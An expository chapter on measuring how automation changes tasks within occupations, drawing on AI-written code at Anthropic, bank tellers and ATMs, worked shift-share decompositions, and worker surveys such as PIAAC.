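# Measuring how automation changes the tasks within occupations

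## Why an occupation's name does not show what its workers do

Automation can move people from one kind of work to another as some occupations shrink and others grow. It can also change what people do while their job titles stay the same. Statistical agencies regularly publish counts of how many people work in each occupation, which show movement between occupations but not changes in the work done under the same title. To measure those changes, researchers need other kinds of data: surveys that ask workers about their activities, databases that describe occupations, and the text of job advertisements.

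Software engineering is a current example. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), published by the news site Infobae, reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Average daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 figure. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. A statistician who classified these engineers in 2024 and again in September 2026 would enter the same occupation code both times.

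The 90% figure describes where the code comes from, not how engineers spend their time. In the prospectus, Anthropic does not define a "contribution" (it could be a line, an edit or a batch of edits) or say how much generated code is used without human changes. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its models were much less capable, and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before. One person estimated that the job had shifted by 70% or more toward reviewing and revising code. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, and they described much supervising and checking. Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as dashboards, documentation and exploratory experiments. Engineers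 therefore handed some tasks to Claude and added others. The survey is decent evidence that the work changed but poor evidence of how much, because the respondents were not anonymous, many volunteered through internal message channels, and they had to remember how they worked a year earlier.

Bank tellers are the standard historical case. American banks began installing automated teller machines in the 1970s and added them quickly from the mid-1990s. The machines dispensed cash and took deposits, which were among tellers' most common tasks. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) reports that a branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by 43% as banks opened more. Together, these changes imply about 7% fewer urban tellers. Meanwhile, tellers handled less cash and did more selling,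 especially to small businesses and other customers whose needs a machine could not meet.

An analyst who looked only at the number of bank tellers would conclude that cash machines had affected them very little. Bessen gives numbers for branches and jobs but only describes how tellers' work changed, without measuring how many hours moved from handling cash to serving customers. His account ends in the early 2010s, so it doesn't cover what has happened to tellers since.

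### Tasks, skills, jobs and occupations

A task is a unit of work activity that produces output, such as checking an invoice or advising a client. A skill is a worker's capability to perform tasks. Autor and Handel (2009), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, treat tasks as characteristics of jobs and human capital, the economist's term for a person's stock of skills, as a characteristic of workers. People build skills slowly through schooling and practice and keep them when they leave a job, but they can change tasks quickly if the job requires it. An engineer who stops writing code still knows how to write it, at least for a while, though some of Anthropic's engineers worried about how long that knowledge would last.

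A job is the position one worker holds. An occupation is a category in an official classification that groups jobs the classifiers consider similar, so two jobs in one occupation can differ in their tasks. The task content of a job or an occupation is its mix of tasks. Researchers measure it by time, frequency, importance, or how often tasks are mentioned in a text, and these measures can give different results. For example, a loan officer may turn down a doubtful application only once a week and still consider this the most important part of the job.

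The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers take over routine tasks, and much of the later research starts from their idea. A routine task in this sense follows explicit rules, so a programmer can codify it for a machine. Autor and Handel give bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production as examples. A dull or frequent task may not qualify. A hotel cleaner does much the same thing every day, but it is hard to write rules for cleaning up whatever a guest has left behind. The 2003 idea fits rather badly with generative AI, meaning software that produces text, code or images. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, point out that this technology seems especially relevant to language-intensive, analytical and creative tasks.

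A change in an occupation's tasks is not, on its own, evidence of automation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, uses "automation" only where a machine performs a task outright or reduces the human time it takes. An airline ticket kiosk changes the ticket agent's tasks but does not meet this definition, because it passes the agent's work on to the traveler.

### Change between occupations, change within them, and differences among workers

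Writers on the future of work often run together three separate facts.

Between-occupation change is a shift in the mix of tasks done across the economy that occurs because some occupations grow and others shrink. If banks dismissed half their tellers and hospitals hired the same number of nurses, workers overall would handle less cash and care for more patients, even though the work of each teller and nurse stayed the same.

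Within-occupation task change occurs when the tasks in an occupation change over time but its name and classification code stay the same. For example, tellers may move from counting notes to selling financial products, and engineers may move from writing code to reviewing it.

Within-occupation dispersion is the difference among workers in the same occupation at one time. For example, one teller may spend the week at the cash window while another sits with business customers. Anthropic's records of how its staff use Claude's coding tool suggest how wide these differences can be. Understanding existing code made up 48.9% of the security team's use, while building new features made up 54.6% of use by the team that trains new models. The records cover only what staff asked of one tool, not the rest of their working day.

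A single survey can show how tasks differ among workers in an occupation, but it takes at least two to show how tasks change over time. Either can occur without the other. All bank tellers might shift toward selling by the same amount, leaving the differences among them unchanged. Or their average mix of tasks might stay the same while some move toward advising and others toward handling cash.

Change between and within occupations can also happen together, as it did in publishing. According to Bessen, before the 1980s graphic designers drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who composed it and sent it back for corrections. Desktop publishing software let designers compose pages themselves. Employment of typesetters fell, and employment of designers rose. A researcher who kept the old description of each occupation and tracked only the two headcounts would conclude that page composition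 was disappearing along with the typesetters, when much of it had moved to the designers.

### The argument for looking inside occupations

Technology acts on tasks and seldom on whole occupations. Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010. Many had disappeared, some because people stopped wanting the service (boardinghouse keepers) and some because a newer technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). He could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of elevator operators. Machines took over a great deal of work in those 60 years, but in almost every case they took over only some of an occupation's tasks.

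Occupations are bundles of tasks. In Autor and Handel's example, flight attendants do both interpersonal and physical work, and managers do both analytical and interpersonal work. If a machine takes over one task in the bundle, someone still has to do the others, and the worker has time for other work.

How much employers and workers change the tasks within an occupation is open to dispute. Autor and Handel model an occupation as an indivisible bundle of tasks, all of which each worker must perform. If bundles stayed that rigid over long periods, a description of an occupation would remain accurate for as long as the occupation existed. But Autor and Handel also assume that workers shift their effort among tasks when the market value of those tasks changes, and historical cases suggest that employers redesign jobs over the years. During the 19th century, power looms automated 98% of the labor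 needed to weave a yard of cloth. Cloth became cheap, and people bought so much more of it that the number of weaving jobs grew. The ability to coordinate work across several looms also became more valuable.

If the mix of tasks within occupations changes, a researcher who fixes each occupation's task content at a starting date will miss that change. The estimate of the total change in tasks will be too small if the change within occupations goes in the same direction as the change from employment shifting between them, and will have the wrong sign if it goes in the opposite direction and is larger.

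Measuring change only by how many people work in each occupation can get its direction wrong, because tasks also change within occupations. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, by Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, compares 371 occupations in 2005 and 2015 using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupational characteristics. The share of workers who chose one of the top two of five answers about time spent making repetitive motions rose from 47.9% to 48.7%. Employment shifted toward less repetitive occupations, which alone would have lowered the share by 0.6 percentage points, but repetition increased within occupations, which alone would have raised it by 1.3 points. (The interaction of the two changes accounts for the remaining 0.1.) If the researchers had used the 2005 job descriptions for both years, they would have reported a decline in repetitive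 work instead of an increase. The changes are small, and O\*NET usually samples only 20 to 40 workers per occupation, so the example is better evidence that fixed job descriptions can reverse the direction of a result than that repetitive work grew.

### Why researchers froze the descriptions anyway

Researchers infer workers' tasks from their occupations mainly because they lack data on the tasks themselves. Autor and Handel explain that the principal datasets on employment and earnings cover a worker's education, potential experience, gender, race and place of birth, but contain essentially nothing on tasks. The datasets do include an occupation code, which researchers use to match workers to task scores from a database that describes occupations. For the United States, this database is either O\*NET or its predecessor, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*.

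A researcher takes a bank teller's survey record, looks up the code for tellers, and attaches the database's score for, say, routine work. Every teller gets the same score, so the data cannot show differences among tellers. If the researcher reuses that score for tellers surveyed in later years, the data cannot show changes in their work either. The average score for the whole economy can then change only when employment shifts between occupations, so the study cannot detect changes in tasks within them. Newer editions of the databases only partly solve this problem, because their compilers update different occupations at different times.

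The best-known forecast of this kind is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation over the next decade or so. According to Bessen, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge by hand whether the computer-controlled equipment of the day, given large amounts of data, could fully automate each of 70 occupations. They decided that 37 could be fully automated, including accountants and auditors, bank loan officers, and messengers and couriers. They then used these judgments and O\*NET's information about occupations to project the risk for the whole workforce.

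Frey and Osborne's method assumes that a machine can take over an occupation as a unit and that every job under one code will be affected in the same way. It also assumes that an occupation's tasks don't change. On that assumption, accountants will keep doing what the database recorded, and once software can do those things, accountants will have nothing left to do. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs were susceptible to automation, but did not predict that those jobs would disappear. Many later reports were less careful and, as Freeman and colleagues recall, warned that robots or algorithms were going to take people's jobs.

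Bessen noted that none of the 37 occupations judged completely automatable had been completely automated by 2016. He took this to mean that either the judgments were wrong or large economic and technical obstacles stood in the way. Other economists have since redone the estimate using individual workers' accounts of their tasks and arrived at a much lower figure. More generally, the fixed traits of occupations may be a poor basis for forecasting employment. In the data that Freeman and colleagues assembled, an occupation's level of automation in 2005 accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how its share of employment changed over the following decade.

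This evidence does not show that partial automation must continue. Bessen's record ends before generative AI, and he allowed that new AI might one day automate whole jobs. If that happened to an occupation, its headcount would capture most of the change, and a fixed description of the occupation would be adequate. At Anthropic, a machine now does most of what once defined an engineer's job, but the job still exists. The change in tasks so far does not show how much longer such jobs will last.

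### What the occupation code does tell

An occupation's name is still informative, because occupations do differ in their tasks. Knowing that one person is a bank teller and another a truck driver tells you a great deal about how they spend their days. Bessen defends using the occupation as a unit of analysis because technologies tend to automate tasks in specific occupations, and much of what workers know is also specific to their occupation. His own results depend on these differences. Computer use varied enough between occupations for him to find that, at the average level of use, it was associated with about 1.7% more employment growth a year in the occupation concerned. Most of that gain disappeared once he accounted for computer-using occupations displacing others. Fixed descriptions of occupations also have a practical advantage, because a score that never changes cannot show false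 movement caused by a reworded question or a new sample of respondents.

Autor and Handel asked individual workers about their tasks and found that tasks vary substantially both between occupations and within them. An occupation code therefore gives real but incomplete information about what a worker does. The amount it leaves out has to be measured, and may well differ by country, period and technology.

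Wang and colleagues offer an early estimate for generative AI. They sampled about 9.4 million of more than 188 million US job postings dated January 2021 to June 2025, and rated each one's exposure, meaning how far generative AI could perform or speed up the tasks it listed. The rating does not measure whether anyone uses the technology. Average exposure rose through early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023 onward, Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline to employers shifting their hiring toward less exposed kinds of job, 39.5% to changes in the tasks listed for the same kind of job, and the rest to the two happening together.

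The 52% gives some support to using occupation codes, as does a second calculation in which shifts among occupations made up about 90% of the part of the decline that observable job characteristics could explain. Fixed scores would still have missed the 39.5%, and might have missed more, because Wang and colleagues define a kind of job by occupation, industry and seniority together. If an employer advertises for fewer junior accountants and more senior ones, their method counts the change as a shift in hiring, even though the occupation is the same and its task content has changed.

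## Splitting a change into within-occupation and between-occupation parts

Wang and colleagues obtained their figures of 52% and 39.5% by shift-share decomposition. This method splits the change in a workforce-wide average into a within-occupation part, a between-occupation part and, in some versions, a third part due to both kinds of change happening together. It requires each occupation's share of employment and a measure of its task content in each of two years.

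Let Wₒ be the share of workers in occupation o, and let Aₒ be that occupation's task content, for instance the fraction of working time that goes to routine tasks. The average for the whole economy is

A = Σ WₒAₒ

where Σ means adding up over all occupations. Let a subscript 0 mark the first year, a subscript 1 the last year, and Δ the change between them. Each last-year value equals the first-year value plus the change, so an occupation's contribution to the last-year average is

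(Wₒ₀ + ΔWₒ)(Aₒ₀ + ΔAₒ) = Wₒ₀Aₒ₀ + Wₒ₀ΔAₒ + Aₒ₀ΔWₒ + ΔWₒΔAₒ

The first term on the right is the occupation's contribution in the first year. Subtracting it and adding up over occupations gives the three-part decomposition:

ΔA = Σ Wₒ₀ΔAₒ (within) + Σ Aₒ₀ΔWₒ (between) + Σ ΔWₒΔAₒ (interaction)

The within part is the change that would have occurred if every occupation had kept its first-year share of employment. The between part is the change that would have occurred if every occupation had kept its first-year tasks. The interaction is the rest of the total change.

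An invented economy has two occupations, clerks and analysts. Clerks fall from 60% to 50% of employment, and the share of their time spent on routine tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Analysts grow from 40% to 50% of employment, and their routine share falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The average routine share across all workers is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.50 in the first year and 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.325 in the last, a change of −0.175.

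| | Clerks | Analysts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within | 0.60 × −0.20 = −0.120 | 0.40 × −0.05 = −0.020 | −0.140 |
| Between | 0.70 × −0.10 = −0.070 | 0.20 × 0.10 = +0.020 | −0.050 |
| Interaction | −0.10 × −0.20 = +0.020 | 0.10 × −0.05 = −0.005 | +0.015 |
| Total | −0.170 | −0.005 | −0.175 |

A study that froze task content at its first-year values would report only the −0.05, less than a third of the real fall.

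The interaction is positive here mainly because of the clerks. The within part overstates the fall in routine time a little, because it applies the clerks' drop to the 60% of workers who were clerks at the start, when only 50% were clerks by the end. In general, an occupation adds to the interaction when its employment share and task content move in the same direction, and subtracts from it when they move in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues found both kinds among their job categories. Because these amounts can cancel, a small interaction does not mean that few occupations changed in both employment share and task content.

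### The choice of weights

The within share is the within part divided by the whole change. In the example it is 0.14 / 0.175, or 80%. That figure depends on using first-year employment as the weights. With last-year employment, the same data give a within part of 0.50 × −0.20 + 0.50 × −0.05 = −0.125 and a within share of 71%. With the average of the two years' employment, the within share is 76%.

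Many studies report only two parts and include the interaction in one or both of them. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019), a study of newspaper job advertisements from 1950 to 2000, includes it in the between part. Its within part uses first-year employment, as above, but its between part multiplies each change in employment share by the occupation's last-year task content: Σ Aₒ₁ΔWₒ. For the clerks and analysts, this gives 0.50 × −0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 = −0.035, which is the earlier between part of −0.05 plus the interaction of 0.015.

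| Version | Within | Between | Interaction | Within share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts, first-year weights | −0.140 | −0.050 | +0.015 | 80% |
| Two parts, interaction in the between part | −0.140 | −0.035 | none | 80% |
| Two parts, average weights | −0.1325 | −0.0425 | none | 76% |
| Two parts, interaction in the within part | −0.125 | −0.050 | none | 71% |

The two-part versions assume that the changes happen in different orders. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (Biewen, 2013) explains this for decompositions in general. The interaction is included in the between part if the tasks change before the workers move, and in the within part if the workers move first. Averaging over the possible orders gives the version with average weights, which economists call a Shapley decomposition. This treats the two kinds of change alike but doesn't show how much they depended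 on each other.

That dependence can be the most interesting thing in the data. Biewen's example is East Germany after reunification, when unemployment rose sharply and the income gap between the employed and the unemployed widened. Combining the higher unemployment with 1990 incomes barely changes the income distribution, because the unemployed then lived on nearly as much as the employed. Combining it with the income gap of a few years later has an extreme effect. The two estimates of the effect of unemployment alone are so different that their average describes neither situation.

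The treatment of the interaction changes the results for clerks and analysts by only a few percentage points, but it can also reverse a sign. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, decomposed changes in the share of couples with equal education in five countries. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of changing preferences on that share was negative when she kept the interaction separate and positive when she assigned it to preferences. The sign did not reverse in the American and Portuguese data, so a researcher who looked only at those countries would have thought the choice unimportant.

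O\*NET contains a similar case. Freeman and colleagues report that the average importance of computer knowledge rose by 0.241 points on a five-point scale between 2005 and 2015, with a within part of 0.235, a between part of −0.012 and an interaction of +0.018. Employment had moved toward occupations that started with less need for computer knowledge, but that need rose faster in the growing occupations. Adding the interaction to the between part would turn −0.012 into +0.006, and a reader would conclude that employment had moved toward computer-intensive work. The within part accounts for nearly all of the increase either way.

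Both Biewen and Naszodi recommend the three-part version. The case for it is good, since a reader can work out every two-part version from the three parts but cannot recover the third number from a two-part table. The three-part version still requires a choice of base year. Using the last year instead of the first gives a within part of −0.125, a between part of −0.035 and an interaction of −0.015, which is the same size as before but has the opposite sign.

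The size of the within-occupation part also depends on the scale used to measure task content. In their main table, Freeman and colleagues measure how automated jobs are by the share of workers who chose the top two of five answers, and the within-occupation part is about 94% of the decline. In their online appendix, they use the average answer, and it is about 66%. Employment and occupations are the same in both calculations. A shift from the lowest answer to the second-lowest changes the average but not the top-two share.

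### Within shares above 100% and below zero

The within share of a change stays between 0 and 100% if all the parts have the same sign, but it can fall below zero or exceed 100% if their signs differ.

The within-occupation share exceeds 100% when employment shifts between occupations offset part of the change within them. In the American data, the share for repetitive motions was well over 100%. Bisello, Peruffo and colleagues (2019), in a study for the European Commission, found the same pattern in Europe, where routine work increased overall even though employment shifts slightly reduced it.

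A negative within share means that the change within occupations went in the opposite direction to the total change. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, scored the tasks in Chinese job advertisements for how far a language model could take them over. Between late 2023 and April 2026, the average score fell by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they held each occupation's weight at its late-2023 level, the average rose by 0.012, so the within share is −100%. Shifts among occupations, including the interaction, lowered the average by 0.024, twice the actual fall. Holding task content fixed can therefore overstate a change as well as understate it.

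When the two parts nearly cancel, the total is close to zero and the within share is almost meaningless. In an extreme example from Atalay and colleagues, mentions of financial skills per 1,000 words of advertising rose by 0.01 from 1960 to 1970, the sum of a within part of −0.27 and a between part of +0.28. The within share was −26.72, or −2,672%, with a standard error of 17.17. A slightly different sample of advertisements could have made the total slightly negative and the within share a large positive number, while barely changing the two parts. It is safer to compare the parts in their original units and to use the within share only where the total is well away from zero.

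Some researchers ignore the signs of the parts so that no share can be negative or exceed 100%. Wang and colleagues take the absolute size of each part in each quarter, add these up over the period, and divide each part's total by the total for all three. Their 52% and 39.5% are calculated this way. They are shares of the total movement in all directions, which is larger than the net change whenever some changes have opposite signs. For the clerks and analysts, the same formula gives 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.05 + 0.015), or 68%. This is a fourth answer from the same data, and it is not comparable with the other three.

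### When the between part has to be small

Several studies find that the within-occupation part is much larger than the between-occupation part. Sometimes this is as much because the between-occupation part is small as because tasks have changed greatly, since employment shifts can change an average only under certain conditions.

The employment shares add up to 100% in both years, so the changes in them add up to zero. It follows that subtracting the same number from every occupation's task content leaves the between part unchanged. If Ā is the simple average of first-year task content across occupations, then

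Σ Aₒ₀ΔWₒ = Σ (Aₒ₀ − Ā)ΔWₒ

The right-hand side is the number of occupations times the covariance between first-year task content and the change in employment share. It is zero if the two are uncorrelated. Even large shifts in employment between occupations will not change average routine time if the growing occupations were, on average, as routine as the shrinking ones.

The second condition is how much employment moves between occupations. The index of dissimilarity measures this as half the sum of the absolute changes in employment shares. It equals the smallest fraction of workers who would have to change occupation to turn the first year's distribution into the last year's. The between part cannot exceed this index times the gap between the highest and lowest task content of any occupation. For clerks and analysts, the index is 0.10 and the gap is 0.50, so the limit is 0.05. The between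 part reaches that limit because all the movement is from the most routine occupation to the least routine.

Both conditions held to some degree in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Freeman and colleagues report that the average correlation between an occupation's O\*NET ratings and its later change in employment share was effectively zero, and that the highest for any rating was below 0.20. Occupations' employment shares in 2005 and 2015 had a correlation of 0.983 and an index of dissimilarity of 0.0775. The weak correlation between ratings and changes in share probably mattered more. For a measure that runs from 0% to 100% across occupations, an index of 0.0775 would allow a between-occupation part of up to 7.75 percentage points, but the largest they found among nine measures of working conditions was 1.1 points.

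Neither condition always holds, and both are more likely to fail over long periods or in a sharp downturn. They may also fail more easily in job advertisements than in employment. An employer can stop advertising for clerks in a month, while the clerks already at work may stay for years, so the mix of advertised jobs can change much more than the mix of jobs that people hold. In the Chinese data, the correlation between an occupation's exposure to language models and its later growth in advertisements was only −0.25, yet shifts among occupations outweighed changes within them. The within-occupation share therefore measures different things in advertisement data and employment data, even for the same country and years.

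### The choice of unit

The decomposition counts any change inside an occupational category as within-occupation change, so the result depends on how the researcher defines the categories. If the researcher put all workers into a single occupation, all change would be within-occupation.

Suppose the clerks in the earlier example are two groups, data-entry clerks and reception clerks, and neither group's tasks change.

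| | First-year employment share | Last-year employment share | Routine time, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerks | 36% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Reception clerks | 24% | 40% | 0.40 |

Together the two groups make up 60% of employment at the start and 50% at the end, and their combined routine time falls from 0.70 to 0.50, as before. But the fall now comes entirely from reception clerks replacing data-entry clerks. With three occupations instead of two and the same figures for analysts, the within part is −0.02, the between part −0.15 and the interaction −0.005. The within share drops from 80% to 11% because movement between the two kinds of clerk no longer counts as a change in what clerks do.

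Researchers can test whether coarse occupation codes are producing the within part by repeating the calculation with finer units. If they are, the within part should shrink. The American classification that Atalay and colleagues use has 110 occupations at its four-digit level and 840 at its six-digit level, and each six-digit code covers many of the job titles that employers print. One code for nurses, for example, includes "iv nurse", "icu nurse" and "rn coordinator". Across five kinds of task, the within share was 88% with both six-digit codes and job titles. Chen and colleagues split occupations by industry, into 22,338 cells, and the within part hardly changed. These checks make it unlikely that coarse categories created those two results, but they can't rule out finer differences among jobs with the same title or in the same cell.

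Finer units can make a change within jobs look like a shift between occupations. If an employer renames its secretaries "administrative assistants" and gives them new duties, the tasks of existing jobs have changed, but a researcher who uses job titles will see one occupation shrink and another grow. Finer units also produce smaller cells, which give noisier averages. Wang and colleagues combine occupation, industry and seniority into 25,349 cells and discard any with fewer than 20 postings in a half-year, which removes about 0.45% of postings.

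The formula requires an occupation's task content in both years, so it can't be applied directly to cells that appear or disappear between them. A job title that did not exist in the first year, for example, has no starting value. Wang and colleagues keep only the cells observed in both 2021 and the later period, and rescale their shares of postings to add up to 100% again. They report that the rescaled average stays close to the original. This approach is reasonable over a few years, but over decades it could discard much of the change, since new kinds of work often arrive under new titles. A broader occupational code would include the new titles, but their arrival would then count as within-occupation change.

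The right unit depends on the question. A researcher testing whether fixed scores for official occupations are misleading should use those occupations as the units, because fixed scores don't capture any change within them. Studying whether employers are redesigning jobs requires units fine enough to separate junior accountants from senior ones. Misclassified workers can distort the split at any level of detail.

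### Accounting and causes

Shift-share decomposition is a descriptive technique. The term *shift-share* also refers to a family of statistical designs, including Bartik instruments, that economists use to estimate the effects of outside shocks. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) distinguishes these designs from the older decomposition. The two methods share some algebra, but a decomposition does not compare people or places affected by a shock with those that were not.

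Neither part corresponds to a particular cause. Suppose the clerks' employer buys software that processes invoices. The firm then needs fewer clerks, and those who remain spend less time on routine work, so the software contributes to the within part, the between part and the interaction. The same numbers could arise without new software if the firm moved its routine work abroad and kept the clerks who dealt with customers. The split therefore does not separate the effect of automation on jobs from everything else.

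Besides software, Freeman and colleagues list several possible reasons for change within occupations: a better-educated workforce, a different mix of industries, stronger competition among firms, employers' power over wages, and new management practices. Employment may shift between occupations because product demand or wages change. Chen and colleagues likewise say their results fit a business cycle as well as they fit the spread of language models, since some of the deepest falls in advertising were in sales-related work.

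Decomposing the change further can rule out some explanations. The occupations most exposed to AI are common in finance, information and professional services, which are also hurt when interest rates rise. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their calculation within each sector and combined the results using fixed sector weights, which removes any change caused by hiring moving between sectors. The within-occupation part kept roughly the same size and timing. The between-occupation part shrank but stayed negative from the third quarter of 2023, so shifts between sectors do not explain the whole decline. Higher interest rates might still explain some of the rest if, for example, they led banks to stop hiring analysts while continuing to hire tellers.

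## Asking individual workers what they do

A decomposition requires a measure of what workers do, and the most direct way to get one is to ask them. A survey of individuals records each person's tasks alongside their occupation code, so researchers can compare people with the same code. Autor and Handel collected such data for the United States through the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, a survey that began with 2,500 people. The main international source is the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its interviewers test the literacy and numeracy of about 5,000 people aged 16 to 65 in each country and ask how often they do various things at work.

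### Choosing the questions

Survey designers need to ask about activities that people in very different jobs will recognize. Nearly everyone answers "never" to a question that is too specific (drafting a lease) and "always" to one that is too general (working with information). Autor and Handel used nine items. Four cover cognitive work: reading, mathematics, solving problems that take a long time, and supervising others. Three cover face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers and trainees, and two cover physical and repetitive work.

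The choice of items limits what a survey can detect. None of the nine items covers writing or checking, so if every software engineer in the sample had moved from writing code to reviewing it, the answers might barely have changed.

Survey designers also have to choose the form of the answer. The share of the working day is closest to what economists want, because changes in it show how much time has moved from one task to another. But few people keep track of their hours, so Autor and Handel offered only four answers, from almost all the time to almost none. The shares also overlap, since a waiter carrying plates can count the same hour as both physical and repetitive. In their 2013 article, 60% of workers spent at least half the day on physical tasks, about 50% on repetitive ones and 29% on managing or supervising, which adds up to more than 100%.

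Frequency is easier to remember, and PIAAC relies on it, but the answers are difficult to turn into numbers. *Back to the Future* (Lorenz and Stephany, 2018), a study of the Austrian labor market, counts a daily task as 1, a task done at least weekly as 1/2, one done at least monthly as 1/7, a rarer one as 1/30 and "never" as 0. On this scale, a worker who starts doing a task every month instead of a few times a year gains about 0.11, but would gain 0.25 if the five answers were evenly spaced. Neither scale measures duration, so a two-minute daily task scores higher than one that takes up every Friday.

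Questions about importance, which O\*NET uses for many of its items, pick up rare but decisive tasks, such as a loan officer refusing an application. However, workers have to judge importance by their own standards, and a surgeon and a receptionist may mean different things by "very important". A task may also seem more important just because a machine has taken over the others.

Questions with concrete thresholds hold every worker's answers to the same standard. Autor and Handel asked for the length of the longest document that people typically read at work, from one page or less to more than 25. They also asked how often people faced problems that took at least 30 minutes to solve, and how often they used mathematics at high-school level or above, which about 24% did at least weekly. These answers describe the level of the work, which "often" and "important" do not. However, they miss any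 change that doesn't cross a threshold. And if new software cuts the time needed to solve a problem from 40 minutes to ten, the worker will stop reporting it, though he or she still solves it.

### Combining answers into scales

Any single answer is a rough guide to a person's work, so researchers usually combine several into a scale. Autor and Handel used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the items that reproduces as much as possible of the variation in the answers. They then rescaled each sum to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people typically differ from the average.)

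Their cognitive scale captures only about 42% of the variation in its four items, because workers who do one of the four activities do not reliably do the others. The correlation between reading long documents and using mathematics, for example, is only 0.17. A supervisor who reads little could have the same score as a lawyer who supervises nobody, so people with the same score may do different work.

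The repetitive-work item shows how wording can keep a question from measuring what researchers intended. Autor and Handel wanted to measure routine, rule-based tasks, so they asked how much of the workday involved "carrying out short, repetitive tasks". In their 2009 working paper, 63% of transport workers answered "almost all the time", compared with 47% of clerical workers, whose record-keeping is a textbook example of work that can be reduced to rules. The answers had a correlation of 0.36 with O\*NET's measure of repetitive physical work but −0.22 with its measure of routine cognitive work, such as checking entries in a ledger. They concluded that many people had counted anything mundane or tedious, including driving and serving customers, which machines of the time could not easily do.

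In the 2013 article they kept the question but combined it with having no face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or trainees. Clerical workers then scored 0.57 on the routine scale, almost the same as transport workers at 0.58. This ranking is more plausible, but the measure is still imperfect, since novelists also work without face-to-face contact with customers. *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries* (Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella, 2020) uses a routine scale built from PIAAC data on how little freedom workers had over the order, method, speed and hours of their work, and how often they read instructions. A nurse on a fixed rota has little choice of hours, but nobody can write complete rules for looking after patients. These scales are all labelled "routine", but they do not necessarily measure the same thing.

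### How much the occupation explains

For the 2009 working paper, Autor and Handel kept 928 of the original 2,500 respondents, in 91 occupations. The largest groups they dropped were 486 people with no usable wage and 573 in occupations with fewer than five usable respondents. For most of the 2013 article, they required only two people per occupation, which gave them 1,333 workers in 241 occupations. They also rearranged the scales.

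| Scale | Items | Variation explained by occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (2009) | Reading, mathematics, long problems, supervising | 48% |
| Interpersonal (2009) | Contact with customers, suppliers, trainees | 33% |
| Physical (2009) | Physical work, repetitive work | 54% |
| Abstract (2013) | Same four as the 2009 cognitive scale | 53% |
| Routine (2013) | Repetitive work, no contact with customers, suppliers or trainees | 48% |
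| Manual (2013) | Physical work | 62% |

The percentages measure how much knowing a worker's occupation improves predictions of that worker's score. If everyone in each occupation gave the same answers, every percentage would be 100%.

The rise from 48% to 53% for the same four cognitive items is largely due to the smaller number of workers per occupation, which fell from about ten in the 2009 sample to fewer than six in the 2013 sample. When an occupation has only two respondents, their average lies fairly close to both answers, whatever they are. Even if tasks had nothing to do with occupation, 91 categories would appear to explain about 10% of the variation among 928 workers, and 241 categories about 18% among 1,333. The standard correction, adjusted R-squared, lowers the two cognitive figures to roughly 42% and 43%. It also lowers the others, to 26% for the interpersonal scale and between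 36% and 54% for the rest.

Occupation accounts for somewhat less than half of the differences in cognitive tasks, but it is still the best single predictor in the data. In the 2013 article, education, experience, language, sex and race together explained 16% to 25% of the variation in the three scales.

The interpersonal figure is the least trustworthy. When Autor and Handel averaged their 2009 scales by occupation and compared them with similar scales from O\*NET, the correlation was 0.82 for cognitive tasks and 0.78 for physical ones, but only 0.19 for interpersonal ones. The survey asked whether people had a lot of contact with customers, suppliers or trainees, but not how demanding it was. Weak questions may account for much of the variation on that scale that occupation doesn't explain.

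### Reporting error and the wage test

The variation in workers' answers that occupation does not explain also includes errors from faulty memory and misread questions. Autor and Handel note that industrial psychologists, who tend to regard an occupation as a coherent, well-defined job, usually treat all of this variation as measurement error. If the psychologists are right, two bank tellers who report different tasks are doing the same work and describing it differently.

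Autor and Handel used wages to test whether the differences in workers' answers were just noise. Noise should not predict who earns more, so they compared the pay of people in the same occupation who reported different tasks. In the 2009 sample, workers one standard deviation higher on the cognitive scale earned about 8 log points (roughly 8%) more per hour, and those one standard deviation higher on the physical scale earned 14 log points (about 13%) less. The 2013 figures are 7 log points more for abstract tasks and 15 less for manual ones. The differences shrank but did not disappear after they also adjusted for education, experience, language, sex and race.

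Agasisti and colleagues repeated the exercise in 20 OECD countries, with a pooled sample of more than 65,000 workers. They could also include each person's PIAAC literacy score, which helps to separate workers' tasks from their ability. They too found that tasks predicted wages within occupations.

These results make it very unlikely that the differences are all noise. Random error normally weakens a relationship of this kind, so the true link between tasks and pay may be stronger than estimated. But the test does not measure how much of the unexplained variation is real, since a scale that was half noise could still predict wages.

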